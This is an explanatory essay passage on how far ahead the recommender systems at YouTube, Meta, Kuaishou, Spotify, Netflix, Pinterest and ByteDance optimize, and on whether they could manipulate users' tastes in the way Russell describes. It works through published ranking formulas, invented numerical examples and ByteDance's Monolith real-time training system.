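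The change was meant to alter what users do. Wang and colleagues write that the surrogate lets the system "nudge the users toward the desired user behavior patterns". They deliberately gave the system an incentive to influence people and said so openly in the paper, though few users will have read it. This incentive is the opposite of the one in Russell's mechanism, because the recommender received a higher reward for making users' interests more varied, which presumably makes users harder to predict.

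### The Learned Ranking Function

All of this work except SlateQ concerned candidate generators. The Learned Ranking Function of Wu and colleagues brought reinforcement learning to the final ordering of videos. YouTube launched it first on the watch page, which suggests videos beside the one playing, and then on the homepage and in Shorts, its feed of short videos. Before that, YouTube used a hand-designed formula to combine its predictions and tuned the settings by Bayesian optimization. SlateQ's estimates may have been among the inputs, but SlateQ was not itself the ranking rule.

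The main reward is users' satisfaction with the videos they watch. Wu and colleagues compare it to a metric from Christakopoulou and colleagues, which combines measured engagement with predicted survey answers. In the title of Wu and colleagues' paper, "long-term user satisfaction" means a discounted sum of these video-by-video scores, not users' answers months later about whether they are glad they spent the time. YouTube also sets minimum levels for other objectives, which the paper does not name.

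To order the page, the system assumes that a user looks at the videos from top to bottom and at each one either clicks, leaves the page or moves on. Wu and colleagues prove that under this assumption the best order comes from scoring each video separately by

score = [ P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) ] · lift

lift = later reward after clicking this video − later reward after leaving the page

The subtraction matters because someone who leaves the page may soon watch something else through the homepage or a search. The figures below are invented to show its effect:

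| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click when seen | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of leaving when seen | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Later reward after a click | 24 | 30 |
| Later reward after leaving | 20 | 20 |
| Score with the subtraction | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Score without it | 16 | 15 |

Without the subtraction, A ranks first largely because the watch page is credited with viewing that would have happened anyway. When Wu and colleagues removed the subtraction in a live test, satisfaction from watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2%, but total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. The optimizer had improved results on the watch page while reducing satisfaction elsewhere, because it didn't adequately account for the rest of the service.

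Wu and colleagues do not give the discount factor, so how far ahead the system looks is partly an inference. They train it continuously on users' activity from the past few days. Its training targets are sums of observed rewards, whereas SlateQ adds a model's estimate of the rewards after the next visit. A reward can therefore count only if it already appears in the data, which limits the horizon to a few days at most. That is longer than the 4 to 10 hours of the original REINFORCE recommender, but far shorter than the months over which Russell thinks people's views change.

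The first version improved YouTube's main satisfaction metric by 0.21%, with an error range of 0.04% to 0.38%. The model of how people move down a page added another 0.66%. As with REINFORCE, these results do not isolate the effect of the horizon. The new system replaced a hand-designed formula with a learned one and also changed what it optimized, and Wu and colleagues report no version that differed only in ignoring later rewards. SlateQ remains the clearest comparison of a short and a long horizon on YouTube.

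The Learned Ranking Function has some of what a learner would need to exploit its influence on users. Each version learns from the behavior of the people it made recommendations to, so any effect it has on them can show up in its data. Its inputs include each video's topic and user details such as demographics, so it could learn that a certain topic tends to keep a certain kind of user watching more over the next few days. But it is a very small model with no direct way to identify individual videos, so it could hardly learn which particular videos change people's minds.

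### What YouTube has published since

YouTube's publications from 2025 and 2026 are more about new models and ways of testing them than about new goals. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a version of the 2021 work that appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025, also includes predicted survey answers in the reward. PLUM, a generative recommender described in 2025, changes how the service finds candidates. The 2026 paper on YouTube's automated experiments is about tuning a ranker's proxy reward against slower business metrics.

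Those slower metrics can detect effects that the ranker's own rewards miss. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a collection of lessons from industry experiments, cites a test in which YouTube diversified its homepage recommendations. The number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and the effect kept growing over more than four months. A later YouTube experiment, described in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024), adjusted the mix of videos to whether a user seemed to want something new or familiar, and also ran for what the company considers a long period. A ranker that learns from a few days of data could detect only the beginning of such an effect, but the people running the test could wait for the rest before deciding what to keep.

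## Long-term value at Meta, Kuaishou, Spotify, Netflix and Pinterest

Large services besides YouTube have tried to optimize for more than the next click. Some use multi-step reinforcement learning. Others predict a later outcome with supervised learning, or give extra weight to immediate reactions that tend to precede it. In the Spotify paper *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) treat all such systems as exceptions, because companies "almost invariably" train their recommendation algorithms on short-term metrics.

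### Notifications at Facebook and Douyin

Facebook was using multi-step RL by 2018 to decide which notifications to send. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the software and reports that models trained with it replaced supervised systems at the company. The policy can send or drop each possible notification, and a neural network estimates the Q-value of each action. The reward reflects what the person does on Facebook and how many notifications they get, according to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the older supervised system could not capture value that arrives long after a notification goes out.

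This problem has only two actions, so it is far easier than choosing among billions of posts. Facebook's engineers could also check whether it needed RL. Before training a policy, their software learns to predict how a user's recorded state will change after each action. It then looks for a feature of the state that the actions affect and that also predicts reward. If there is none, the problem reduces to a bandit. This is in effect a search for the path from action to user to later reward in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, but it can only find effects on features that the company records.

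In a live test, the RL policy at first performed as well as the system it was meant to replace. It did better than that system over the following days, as it retrained daily on data from its own decisions.

ByteDance has built a more elaborate system for Douyin, its Chinese video app. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that decides whether to send a notification now and another that decides when to consider the next one, up to 24 hours later. The sending model receives a reward of 1 when the user becomes active and no further reward after that, and it is penalized if the user turns notifications off. It uses Q-values, so a notification can get credit for activity later in the planning period, typically a day. The system raised the number of days on which people used the app by 0.28% and cut the rate at which they disabled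 notifications by 1.9%. It now runs across Douyin, which has more than a billion users.

Facebook's software, which Kasirzadeh and Evans cited, shows that a large company used multi-step RL on real users. But the policy controls when to notify people, so it has little influence on the opinions or interests they encounter once they open the app.

### One-step policy improvement in Meta's auctions

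Meta later applied RL to an auction-based recommender, the kind of system that allocates advertising slots. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, started from an auction that ranks each ad by the advertiser's bid times the predicted chance of a conversion, such as a purchase or a subscription. They left this auction score f in place and added an estimate of future conversions:

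score(s, a) = (1 − α) · f(s, a) + α · Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the discounted number of conversions to expect if the system shows ad a now and the *existing* auction makes every later choice. Xu and colleagues estimate it with a method called SARSA, which learns from pairs of consecutive interactions. After each pair, it moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ^τ · Q(s′, a′)

where τ is the number of days between the two interactions and a′ is the ad that the existing auction actually showed next. Q-learning would use the best available ad in place of a′, which is harder to learn from logs that a different policy produced.

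Choosing better actions according to the old policy's Q-values is called one-step policy improvement. An invented example with α = 0.96, the value Meta used, shows how it works here:

| Ad | Auction score f | Long-run value Q | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.05 | 2.048 |
| B | 49 | 0.10 | 2.056 |
| C | 42 | 0.14 | 1.814 |

The auction alone would show A, but the combined score picks B. Since A has the higher auction score, B can only have won because its Q is higher. The same reasoning holds for any state and any α above 0, so whenever the new rule picks a different ad from the old one, that ad has more expected conversions.

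That argument covers a single departure from the old rule, with the old auction used afterwards. But the new rule also makes the later choices. Each time, it picks either what the old rule would have picked or something with a higher Q, so every further departure adds to the expected total. Xu and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that, if the Q-values are exact, the new rule never yields fewer long-run conversions than the old one. In practice a neural network estimates the Q-values, so the proof is a reason to try the method but does not guarantee its results.

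A full policy-improvement step would ignore f and show C. Meta did not want to depart that far from the auction that earns its revenue, so it chose α to keep the Q term below 8% of the combined score. Q contributes this little even with α at 0.96 because the auction score is on a much larger scale. The long-run estimate therefore changes which ad is shown mainly when the ads' auction scores were already close.

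The estimates cover about 14 days of conversions, which Xu and colleagues equate to a daily discount factor of roughly 0.8. They tested the system for six weeks on 40 million users, with another 40 million as controls, and conversions rose by 4% to 10%. The paper does not report a full launch.

The rise may not come entirely from the longer horizon. Q includes the immediate conversion as well as later ones, so adding it gives conversions more weight relative to bids even if there is no effect on later days. A version with γ = 0 would have separated the two effects, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

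They also write that a good policy works partly by "transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert". This is the mechanism Russell describes, with purchases in place of clicks. In their model, the state includes a summary of the user's past interactions, so moving to a state with a higher propensity to convert could mean that the user has seen a product before or has come to want it.

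### Return time at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, applied multi-step RL to the main ranking of its videos and rewarded it directly for bringing people back. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, measure the time from the end of one visit to the start of the next. If T₁ is the gap after the present visit, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on, the policy tries to minimize

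T₁ + γ·T₂ + γ²·T₃ + …

with γ = 0.95. Nothing is discounted within a visit, so the first video of an evening can get as much credit for an early return as the last.

A discount factor of 0.95 per visit gives an effective horizon of about 20 visits, since 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. That is four days for someone who opens the app five times a day and nearly three weeks for someone who opens it once a day. This is the longest horizon among the multi-step RL systems described so far that control a video feed.

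This RL policy has much less control over what people see. Each time the app needs more videos, other models predict eight reactions to every candidate, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. The policy gives each prediction a weight between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. For one user, the policy can thus favor videos likely to draw comments, and for another, videos likely to hold their attention. It cannot single out a video for its effect on people unless the eight predictions distinguish that video from the others.

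Return times depend on many things besides the feed, so Cai and colleagues divide each one by an estimate of how long the user would take to come back after such a visit. The policy is then rewarded when users return sooner than expected. They also train separate policies for more and less active users, because otherwise the habits of the most active would dominate. A second reward, for watch time and interactions, provides feedback before the user returns. It probably also makes the policy less likely to shorten visits, which could bring people back sooner without making them use the app more.

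A simulation built from Kuaishou's data gives a rough idea of how much the longer horizon contributes. Users returned after an average of 2.036 days when a standard search method set the weights, 2.001 days with a simple RL version that counted only the next return, and 1.961 days when that version also counted later returns (γ = 0.9). With the full system, the average was 1.892 days. Counting later returns accounts for a little over a quarter of the total improvement.

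In the live test, which also compared the system with the search method, people opened the app 0.45% more often by day 100, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 0.053%. Most of the gains came suddenly between days 80 and 100, and Cai and colleagues do not explain why. Kuaishou fully launched the system but has since also built OneRec, a generative recommender.

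### Podcast habits at Spotify

Spotify's system has a fixed horizon of 60 days and involves no trial-and-error learning on users. Maystre, Russo and Zhao noticed that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. They therefore kept Spotify's existing model of whether someone will try a show and added the model mentioned earlier that forecasts on how many days they will come back to it. The score is

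score = P(listen today) · (1 + expected later days of listening)

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would then return to it on two days, and a 6% chance of trying a daily news show but would then return to it on 12. The interview show scores 0.30 and the news show 0.78, so Spotify recommends the news show.

The second model is an ordinary regression on data from past listeners. Maystre and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the formula approximates the Q-value of a recommendation under Spotify's existing policy. Ranking by the formula is one-step policy improvement, as at Meta, but it doesn't use SARSA's step-by-step learning.

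The formula credits a recommendation only with later listening to the same show, and this assumption matters for the manipulation argument. If a podcast made someone keener on true crime in general and they went on to play ten other true-crime shows, the recommendation would get no credit for those ten. The system therefore has no incentive to shift people's tastes across the catalog, even though its horizon is two months. It does have an incentive to find shows that become a habit, and it can't distinguish a show that suits its listeners from one that changes them so that they keep listening.

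Spotify's live tests isolate the value of a longer horizon unusually well, because the control group got recommendations from the same short-term model without the second term. In the first test, each user saw one recommendation in a banner on the home screen. For 63% of users, the versions under test did not all choose the same show. Fewer of these users tried the recommended show under the long-term policy, but over 60 days they spent 81% more minutes on it and listened on 32% more days.

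The 81% refers only to time spent on one recommended show. A second, nine-week test on a whole row of suggested podcasts measured total podcast listening, which was 1.7% higher in the eighth week. The effect took weeks to build, so an early reading would have understated it. Spotify now uses the method in several parts of its app.

A show that came out last week has no 60-day record to learn from. *Impatient Bandits* keeps updating its estimate for each item by combining early signs with whatever long-term results have arrived. A bandit then uses the estimates to decide which new items to try on more people. In a live test, this approach did better than methods that relied on short-term proxies alone or waited for the full result.

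### Proxy rewards at Netflix

Netflix wants people to keep their subscriptions, but it does not train its recommender on renewals. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical to optimize for retention alone. They treat recommendation as a contextual bandit problem with a proxy reward calculated from whether a member plays a recommended title, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up.

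Some feedback takes weeks to arrive. A member may watch a few minutes of a series today and finish it next month, but Netflix has to retrain the bandit sooner to keep up with new titles. It therefore predicts the missing feedback from what it has observed so far and calculates the reward from that prediction. This lets a learner with a one-step horizon account for outcomes weeks later, as long as they concern the title it recommended.

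The engineers search for better proxies by hand. They form a hypothesis about what reflects satisfaction, define a new reward, train a new bandit on it and run a live test. Pan and colleagues report that models which predict the proxy more accurately often fail to improve the company's longer-term metrics, or even worsen them. They attribute this to the gap between the proxy and actual satisfaction, and they usually adjust the proxy until the more accurate model also does better in the live test.

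*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), Netflix's newest published ranker, builds on the same idea. It turns a member's history into text, which a language model trained on Netflix data uses to score the whole catalog. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each past engagement tends to precede good long-term outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalog. Training multiplies each example's loss by a weight based on these estimates.

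Suppose members in a certain situation play film A 60% of the time and series B 40% of the time. With ordinary training, the model would learn those probabilities. If the reward models give B twice the weight of A, the proportions become 0.6 to 0.8, and the model learns 43% for A and 57% for B. It still imitates members' choices, but with more weight on those with higher rewards. This is mathematically the same as YouTube's REINFORCE training without the importance weights.

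Early experiments with actual RL gave further gains, but Li and colleagues put it off because training cost too much. The ranker improved Netflix's core metric, which the paper does not name, by 0.006% in a four-week test on about 10% of traffic. The test compared a language model with an older kind of network, so it does not show how much the long-term weights contributed.

### What Pinterest learned to reward

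*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, July 2026) describes in unusual detail how Pinterest's engineers chose signals to stand in for retention. They began with people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then became regular users, active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks. The engineers wanted to know what this 4% had done differently on the day before the change.

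They started with 174 measures of activity and combined them into about a thousand. People who see more posts do more of everything, so they divided each count by the number of posts seen and compared the result with the same person's recent habits. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict who would become a regular user. Given one person who became a regular user and one who did not, it ranked them correctly 65% to 70% of the time. This is far from reliable for individuals but was enough to rank the candidate signals.

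Adjusting for the number of posts (which Pinterest calls Pins) seen reversed several results. Clicking on posts and interacting lightly with many categories looked like good signs before the adjustment and bad ones after it. Saving posts, engaging deeply across several categories and following a chain of related posts, which Pinterest's engineers call a "rabbit hole", remained good signs.

Two further analyses connect these actions with retention. The first estimates how many more screens of posts a person will view before leaving, based on what they have just done. Someone who has opened and saved a post on the home feed views 7.8 more screens on average, compared with 4.5 for someone who is only on the home feed. The second finds that people return about 2.2 hours sooner after visits longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. Deeper actions are therefore linked to longer sessions,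 which are linked to faster return and so to higher retention.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these links are observational. Someone planning a wedding will save more posts, stay longer and come back sooner, whatever the feed shows them. The engineers needed live tests to find out whether causing more saves would also cause more visits.

The main reward adds up what a person does during the rest of the session after opening a post:

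R = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

where r is positive for actions such as saving, downloading or taking a screenshot. If each action is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, someone who saves the first related post and downloads the third earns the original post a reward of 1.81.

This is the discounted sum from reinforcement learning, but Pinterest uses it as a label for supervised learning. The ranking network has an extra output, or prediction head, that predicts the downstream reward, and the value model adds this prediction to those for immediate clicks and saves. Wang and colleagues avoided policy gradients, the method behind REINFORCE, because they are hard to train and to transfer between parts of the app. The drawback, as with Spotify's label, is that the model cannot plan its own sequence.

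An automated search outside the ranker sets the weight on each prediction to raise retention-related metrics while leaving immediate engagement unchanged. Pinterest also rebuilt its data system so engineers can try a new reward definition in about two days instead of three weeks.

In live tests on Pinterest's home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of successful sessions by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%. A session counts as successful if the person does at least one of several things, such as searching, saving or opening a post, which is a modest standard. The increase in successful sessions was twice as large among less active users (0.48%) as among core users (0.24%). Pinterest has since added rewards for later actions to its search, related-post and notification rankers.

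To encourage people to take up new interests, Pinterest doubles the training weight of a post when someone engages with it even though it resembles none of their established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%. Like YouTube's reward for variety, this deliberately rewards a recommender for changing what people do, though the label here covers only the post itself.

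The engineers had more trouble with a penalty for posts that people open and abandon almost at once. They compared seven versions on past data and chose to penalize visits shorter than one second. Overall results on the home feed improved in the live test, but over a longer period, less active users engaged less and came back less often. The change also drew activity away from other parts of the app.

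The cutoff was too long for less active users, whom the company most wanted to retain. The chance that opening a post leads to a save or another useful action rises sharply at about one second for core users, but at about half a second for less active users. The penalty therefore suppressed posts that less active users had found useful after a brief look. The first overall result alone would have led the company to keep the change, even though it was driving these users away. With a half-second cutoff for them, successful sessions rose by 0.16%, and the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups.

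### A reinforcement learner that ignores the future

Two months earlier, Pinterest had published an RL system that optimizes only for the current request. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) sets the discount factor to 0. Each time someone loads the home feed, the system chooses the weights on two of the ranker's predictions, one for saving a post and one for going on to related posts. Each weight has seven settings, which gives 49 combinations.

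Pinterest used random combinations of weights for 1.25% of requests to learn their effects. It then trained a network to predict, for each person and combination, the chance of at least one save and of at least one view of a related post. Staff control how much each prediction counts with a single setting, which they can change without retraining. Favoring saves raised them by up to 2.26% but did not increase successful sessions. A setting that favored related posts more raised successful sessions by 0.13%. When Zhou and colleagues gave everyone the average of the weights the system had chosen, most of the benefit disappeared, so most of the gain came from adapting the weights to each request.

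The system runs on Pinterest's home feed. For each request, it chooses a set of ranking weights, which is almost the same action that Kuaishou's policy takes. But it doesn't count any future visits, while Kuaishou's policy counts about 20. Zhou and colleagues list its neglect of future engagement and retention as a limitation. The horizon of Pinterest's supervised model, meanwhile, extends to the end of the session.

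### The systems by horizon

| System | Horizon | Method | What it controls | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest weight tuner | One request | One-step RL | Two ranking weights | Deployed |
| Pinterest downstream rewards | Mostly the rest of the session | Supervised prediction | Part of the ranking score | Deployed on four surfaces |
| Facebook notifications | More than one notification | Q-learning | Send or drop | Replaced a supervised system |
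| Douyin notifications | About a day | Q-values and sequence models | Whether and when to send | Fully deployed |
| Meta auctions | About 14 days | SARSA | Under 8% of the score | Six-week test |
| Kuaishou return time | About 20 visits | Multi-step RL | Eight ranking weights | Fully launched |
| Netflix proxy rewards | Weeks, for the recommended title | Contextual bandit | Choice of titles | In use |
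| Netflix GenRec | Proxies for later return | Weighted supervised learning | Ranking of the catalog | Four-week test |
| Spotify podcasts | 60 days, for the recommended show | Supervised prediction | One banner or row | In production |

Some recommender systems outside YouTube also have long horizons, but their control or their reward is narrow. The multi-step RL systems that look days or weeks ahead adjust only a few weights or a small part of a score. Spotify's reward covers two months but counts only one show. The strongest form of Russell's argument requires a system that chooses individual posts by their effect on everything a person will do over the following months, and none of these systems does that.

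This list is a poor guide to how common such systems are, because employees of the companies wrote almost all of the papers, usually about projects that worked. If a team tried 20 long-term rewards that had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one showed a significant improvement (using the upper tail of a standard 5% test), and the team would probably publish that one. The reported gains are therefore probably too large on average. The papers do report some failures, such as Netflix's flat test results and Pinterest's first penalty, but mainly as steps toward a success.

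Long horizons are probably more common in the literature than in actual feeds, because a ranker that optimizes for results over months makes a more interesting paper than one that predicts clicks slightly better. Authors also have a reason to describe everyone else as short-sighted, so the claim from Spotify that nearly all companies optimize for the short term may be exaggerated. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest write that the field has been moving toward long-term engagement, but neither their paper nor Spotify's counts how many systems use each approach.

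Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a company that had found a very effective way to bring people back would have good reason to hide it from competitors. It would have even more reason to hide a way of changing users' tastes for profit. The papers also rarely record when a system is retired, so one that was "fully launched" at Kuaishou in 2023 may no longer be in use.

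## What TikTok optimizes and how fast it learns

TikTok has a reputation for learning what people want faster than any other app. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a filing in an American lawsuit over the app's ownership, calls its recommendation algorithm "notoriously effective" and quotes a journalist saying it "Reads Your Mind". Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that less was known about this algorithm than about those of the other major platforms. The main public evidence is a leaked formula, official explanations of TikTok's Chinese sister app Douyin, and an engineering paper from ByteDance, the Chinese company that built both apps.

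### The leaked formula

In December 2021 Ben Smith of The New York Times reported on an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which came from TikTok's engineering team in Beijing, according to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*. The newspaper did not publish the document, but Gizmodo reported that a TikTok spokesperson had confirmed it was authentic. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary of Smith's article, gives the document's simplified formula for scoring a video:

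score = P(like) · V(like) + P(comment) · V(comment) + E(play time) · V(play time) + P(play) · V(play)

The Times did not define the symbols. *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets P and E as a model's predictions of what this user will do with this video, and V as the value the company places on each action. On that reading, TikTok used the same kind of weighted sum as Facebook and X, and its horizon ended when the user swiped to the next video. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" (quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data*, 2021). He credited TikTok's success to its huge amount of data and to engaged users who are happy to let an algorithm choose for them.

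This reading is probably right, but it is an inference. If E(play time) covered all the viewing left in the session, the formula would have a longer horizon.

The real score must also contain more than these four terms. Narayanan notes that TikTok's documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong signal, yet the formula has no term for it. Predicted play time alone would usually favor longer videos. A 10-second clip that everyone finishes averages 10 seconds of play time per viewer, while a two-minute video averages 75 if half its viewers leave after 30 seconds and the rest finish it. But clips under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after it allowed longer ones, which Narayanan thinks may be because people are more likely to finish them.

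TikTok differs more clearly from its rivals in how much its ranking score determines what users see. On Facebook, the people and pages a user follows have traditionally supplied most of the candidates. TikTok users spend almost all their time on the For You page, where following matters much less. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which an account's most viewed video was on average 64 times as popular as its median video on TikTok, compared with 40 times on YouTube. He thinks this inequality tends to grow as algorithms replace subscriptions. Because little else determines what TikTok users see, a short-sighted score can exert a lot of optimization pressure.

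### Retention as a company goal

The same document describes goals that extend well beyond a single video. TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* says TikTok prioritizes retention and time spent. The Verge Today's *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021) lists four objectives from the Times report: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value.

The simplified formula does not include a prediction of whether a particular video will bring someone back next month. TikTok staff could still pursue retention through the V terms, much as Facebook used its hand-set weights for longer-term aims, but the published accounts of the document do not cover how TikTok sets these values.

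The document does describe one way the longer-term goals affect the feed. It says that someone who keeps getting the same kind of video will soon get bored and close the app, so TikTok may insert a "forced recommendation" of something different. A ranker that only predicts reactions would detect boredom once the user started skipping videos. A rule like this can act earlier because the people who wrote it anticipated the boredom, so the ranker does not need to learn to do so.

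Like YouTube's reward for variety, such a rule broadens what people watch, which is the opposite of what Russell's mechanism would favor.

### What Douyin says about its feed

Douyin has described its objectives more recently, on a website that explains the principles behind its recommendations. Its president, Han Shangyou, announced the site on March 30, 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). China's internet regulator had begun a campaign against the misuse of algorithms some months earlier. In August 2025, Beijing's regulator said it had ordered large platforms, including Douyin, to publish the rationale, objectives and mechanisms of their algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025).

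Douyin's account resembles the leaked formula. Models predict a user's actions, Douyin gives each action a value, and the app shows the video with the highest score, according to *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, BestHub's English version of an article from Douyin's site. The site describes the process as finding correlations between behavior and features of the content "rather than understanding the content itself", as quoted in Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds lights recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*.

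Other steps then change the order. According to Ganhuoku, a Chinese website that covered the launch, Douyin regroups videos before users see them so that similar ones do not pile up. 心月 reported on the Chinese news site Huanqiu that in March 2026 the company added an interactive demonstration with an imaginary user. Visitors can turn a clock to see how the recommendations change with the time of day, or move a slider that makes the list more diverse by adding random variation.

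This is better evidence about what Douyin predicts than about what it doesn't. Ganhuoku reports that the site describes "multi-objective" modeling, and one of those objectives could be whether the user returns tomorrow. Douyin also has an interest in presenting its algorithm as limited. In one article, it argues that users' choices make internet celebrities famous, since the algorithm can only estimate actions such as likes and shares. That may be accurate, but it also shifts responsibility from the company to its users.

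ByteDance rewards its deployed Douyin notification system, described earlier, for bringing people back, so the company has the data and skills to train on return visits. That doesn't mean the video feed uses the same reward.

### How Monolith learns within minutes

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance system that can learn from a user's action and change the recommendations within minutes. According to the paper, the system runs in BytePlus Recommend, a product for other businesses. The paper never mentions TikTok, but it is reasonable to infer that TikTok uses something similar, because ByteDance also built TikTok and the paper gives short-video ranking as an example. The details below are documented only for Monolith.

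Most of a recommender's parameters are embeddings of individual users, videos and other features. Many systems store them in a table of fixed size and use a hash function to assign each one to a row. Two users or videos can then collide, meaning they share a row and the model represents both with the same numbers. Monolith gives each user, video or other feature its own row by using cuckoo hashing, in which every entry has two possible places. If a new entry's place is taken, the existing entry moves to its other place, which may displace another entry, and so on until everything fits.

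A table that never merges entries would soon fill the available memory. Monolith therefore ignores users and videos that appear only a few times, and deletes embeddings that have been inactive for a set period. In tests on movie ratings and on a live ByteDance recommender, the models with no merged entries were consistently more accurate.

Training takes place as a continuous stream:

1. One queue receives users' actions, and another receives the features that the model had when it made each recommendation.
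2. A program called a joiner matches each action to its recommendation, which produces a training example.
3. A training machine updates its copy of the model with that example.
4. The system copies the changed parameters to the machines that serve users.

The last step is difficult because a model can take up several terabytes. About once a minute, Monolith copies only the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, it sends only about 400 megabytes. The rest of the neural network, which combines the embeddings into predictions, changes much more slowly, so Monolith copies it once a day, when few people are online.

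So the changes within minutes are mainly to the model's representations of particular users and videos. A general strategy, such as showing one kind of video to prepare people for another, would probably depend more on the part of the network that updates more slowly.

To measure how much fresh parameters help, Liu and colleagues used a public dataset covering seven days of ads. They trained a model on the first five days, then split the last two into small pieces and tested the model on each piece before training on it. They evaluated the model by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

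| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Shortening the update interval from five hours to one hour added 0.12 percentage points, and shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02. The benefit was much larger in a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, where AUC was 14% to 18% higher than under batch training, which learns from stored data in bulk. Liu and colleagues do not say how old the batch model was or how they calculated the percentages. Neither test compares updates every minute with updates every hour, and both measure the accuracy of ad predictions, so they do not show how much fast learning increases viewing on a video feed.

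ByteDance gave up some reliability for this speed. The usual protection against machine failure is to save copies of the model often. Monolith saves one copy a day, so a failed machine can lose a day of learning. Liu and colleagues estimate that if a model is spread over 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% daily chance of failing, one machine would fail about every ten days. With 15 million daily users, each failure would erase one day's feedback from about 15,000 of them, which the engineers consider acceptable. They also accept that predictions combine minutes-old embeddings with a network that may be a day old.

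### Faster learning with the same horizon

The speed at which a model learns and the horizon over which it optimizes are separate settings. In ordinary training, each example moves the model's parameters θ by a small step:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇ loss( p(x, a), y )

Here η sets the size of the step, and ∇ loss is the direction in which the error grows fastest. Monolith shortens the time it takes for a user's action to affect the feed through θ(new). The horizon depends on the outcome y. If y records whether the user finished the video, the model learns to predict whether people finish videos whether it updates every minute or every night, but updating every minute gives it fresher data.

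The same holds for repeated retraining. In the earlier example of a user who leans toward sports, the model's estimate had almost settled after three rounds. If each round brought in enough data, the estimate would take three days to get that far with daily retraining and three hours with hourly retraining. Either way, it would settle at the same stable point and never reach the exaggerated estimate that makes the user more predictable.

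Monolith could also train on longer-term outcomes. People sometimes buy a product days after they see it, so the joiner keeps the details of old recommendations on disk until the purchase data arrives. It could handle a return visit the next day the same way. But that outcome would take a day to arrive, so it could not help the model evaluate a video posted an hour ago. Real-time training is most useful for immediate reactions, which gives a company that relies on it some reason to keep its objectives short-term.

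Fast learning can look like planning to a user. Suppose someone finishes 40% of cooking videos, 30% of videos about restaurant kitchens and 10% of videos about making knives. Each cooking video they see raises their completion rate for restaurant videos by 2 percentage points, and each restaurant video raises their rate for knife videos by 3. A ranker that updates after every video and always shows the kind with the highest current rate will show six cooking videos, then 11 about restaurant kitchens, and the 18th video will be about making knives. At each step the ranker only chose what the user was most likely to finish, but the user never searched for knives and may feel that the app led them there on purpose.

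Now suppose the same person finishes only 5% of chess videos at first, but each one they see raises this by 3 points, up to a maximum of 70%. Over 100 videos, three recommenders would do as follows:

| Recommender | What it shows | Videos finished |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, updated overnight | 100 cooking | 40 |
| Short-sighted, updated after every video | 6 cooking, 11 restaurant, 83 knives | about 43 |
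| Far-sighted | 100 chess | about 63 |

The fast ranker never shows chess because something else always scores higher, and updating it every second would not change that. The far-sighted recommender does worse at first but is ahead of the fast one from the 27th video onward. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the far-sighted recommender might make the same choices as the fast one.

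The sign of planning is therefore an early loss that the system accepts for a later gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated learner did this when it showed left-wing users right-wing posts that they seldom clicked. Users of a real feed can't identify such a loss by themselves, because a video that seems out of place may be part of a sequence that brings a later gain, a forced recommendation, a random variation or a bad prediction.

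Many rankers take the user's recent history as an input, so their scores change as soon as the user watches or skips something, even if every parameter stays the same. An app can therefore adapt within minutes without retraining that fast. If TikTok seems to have learned something during a single visit, that is weak evidence that it trains in real time and no evidence that it optimizes for long-term outcomes.

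### The American version since January 2026

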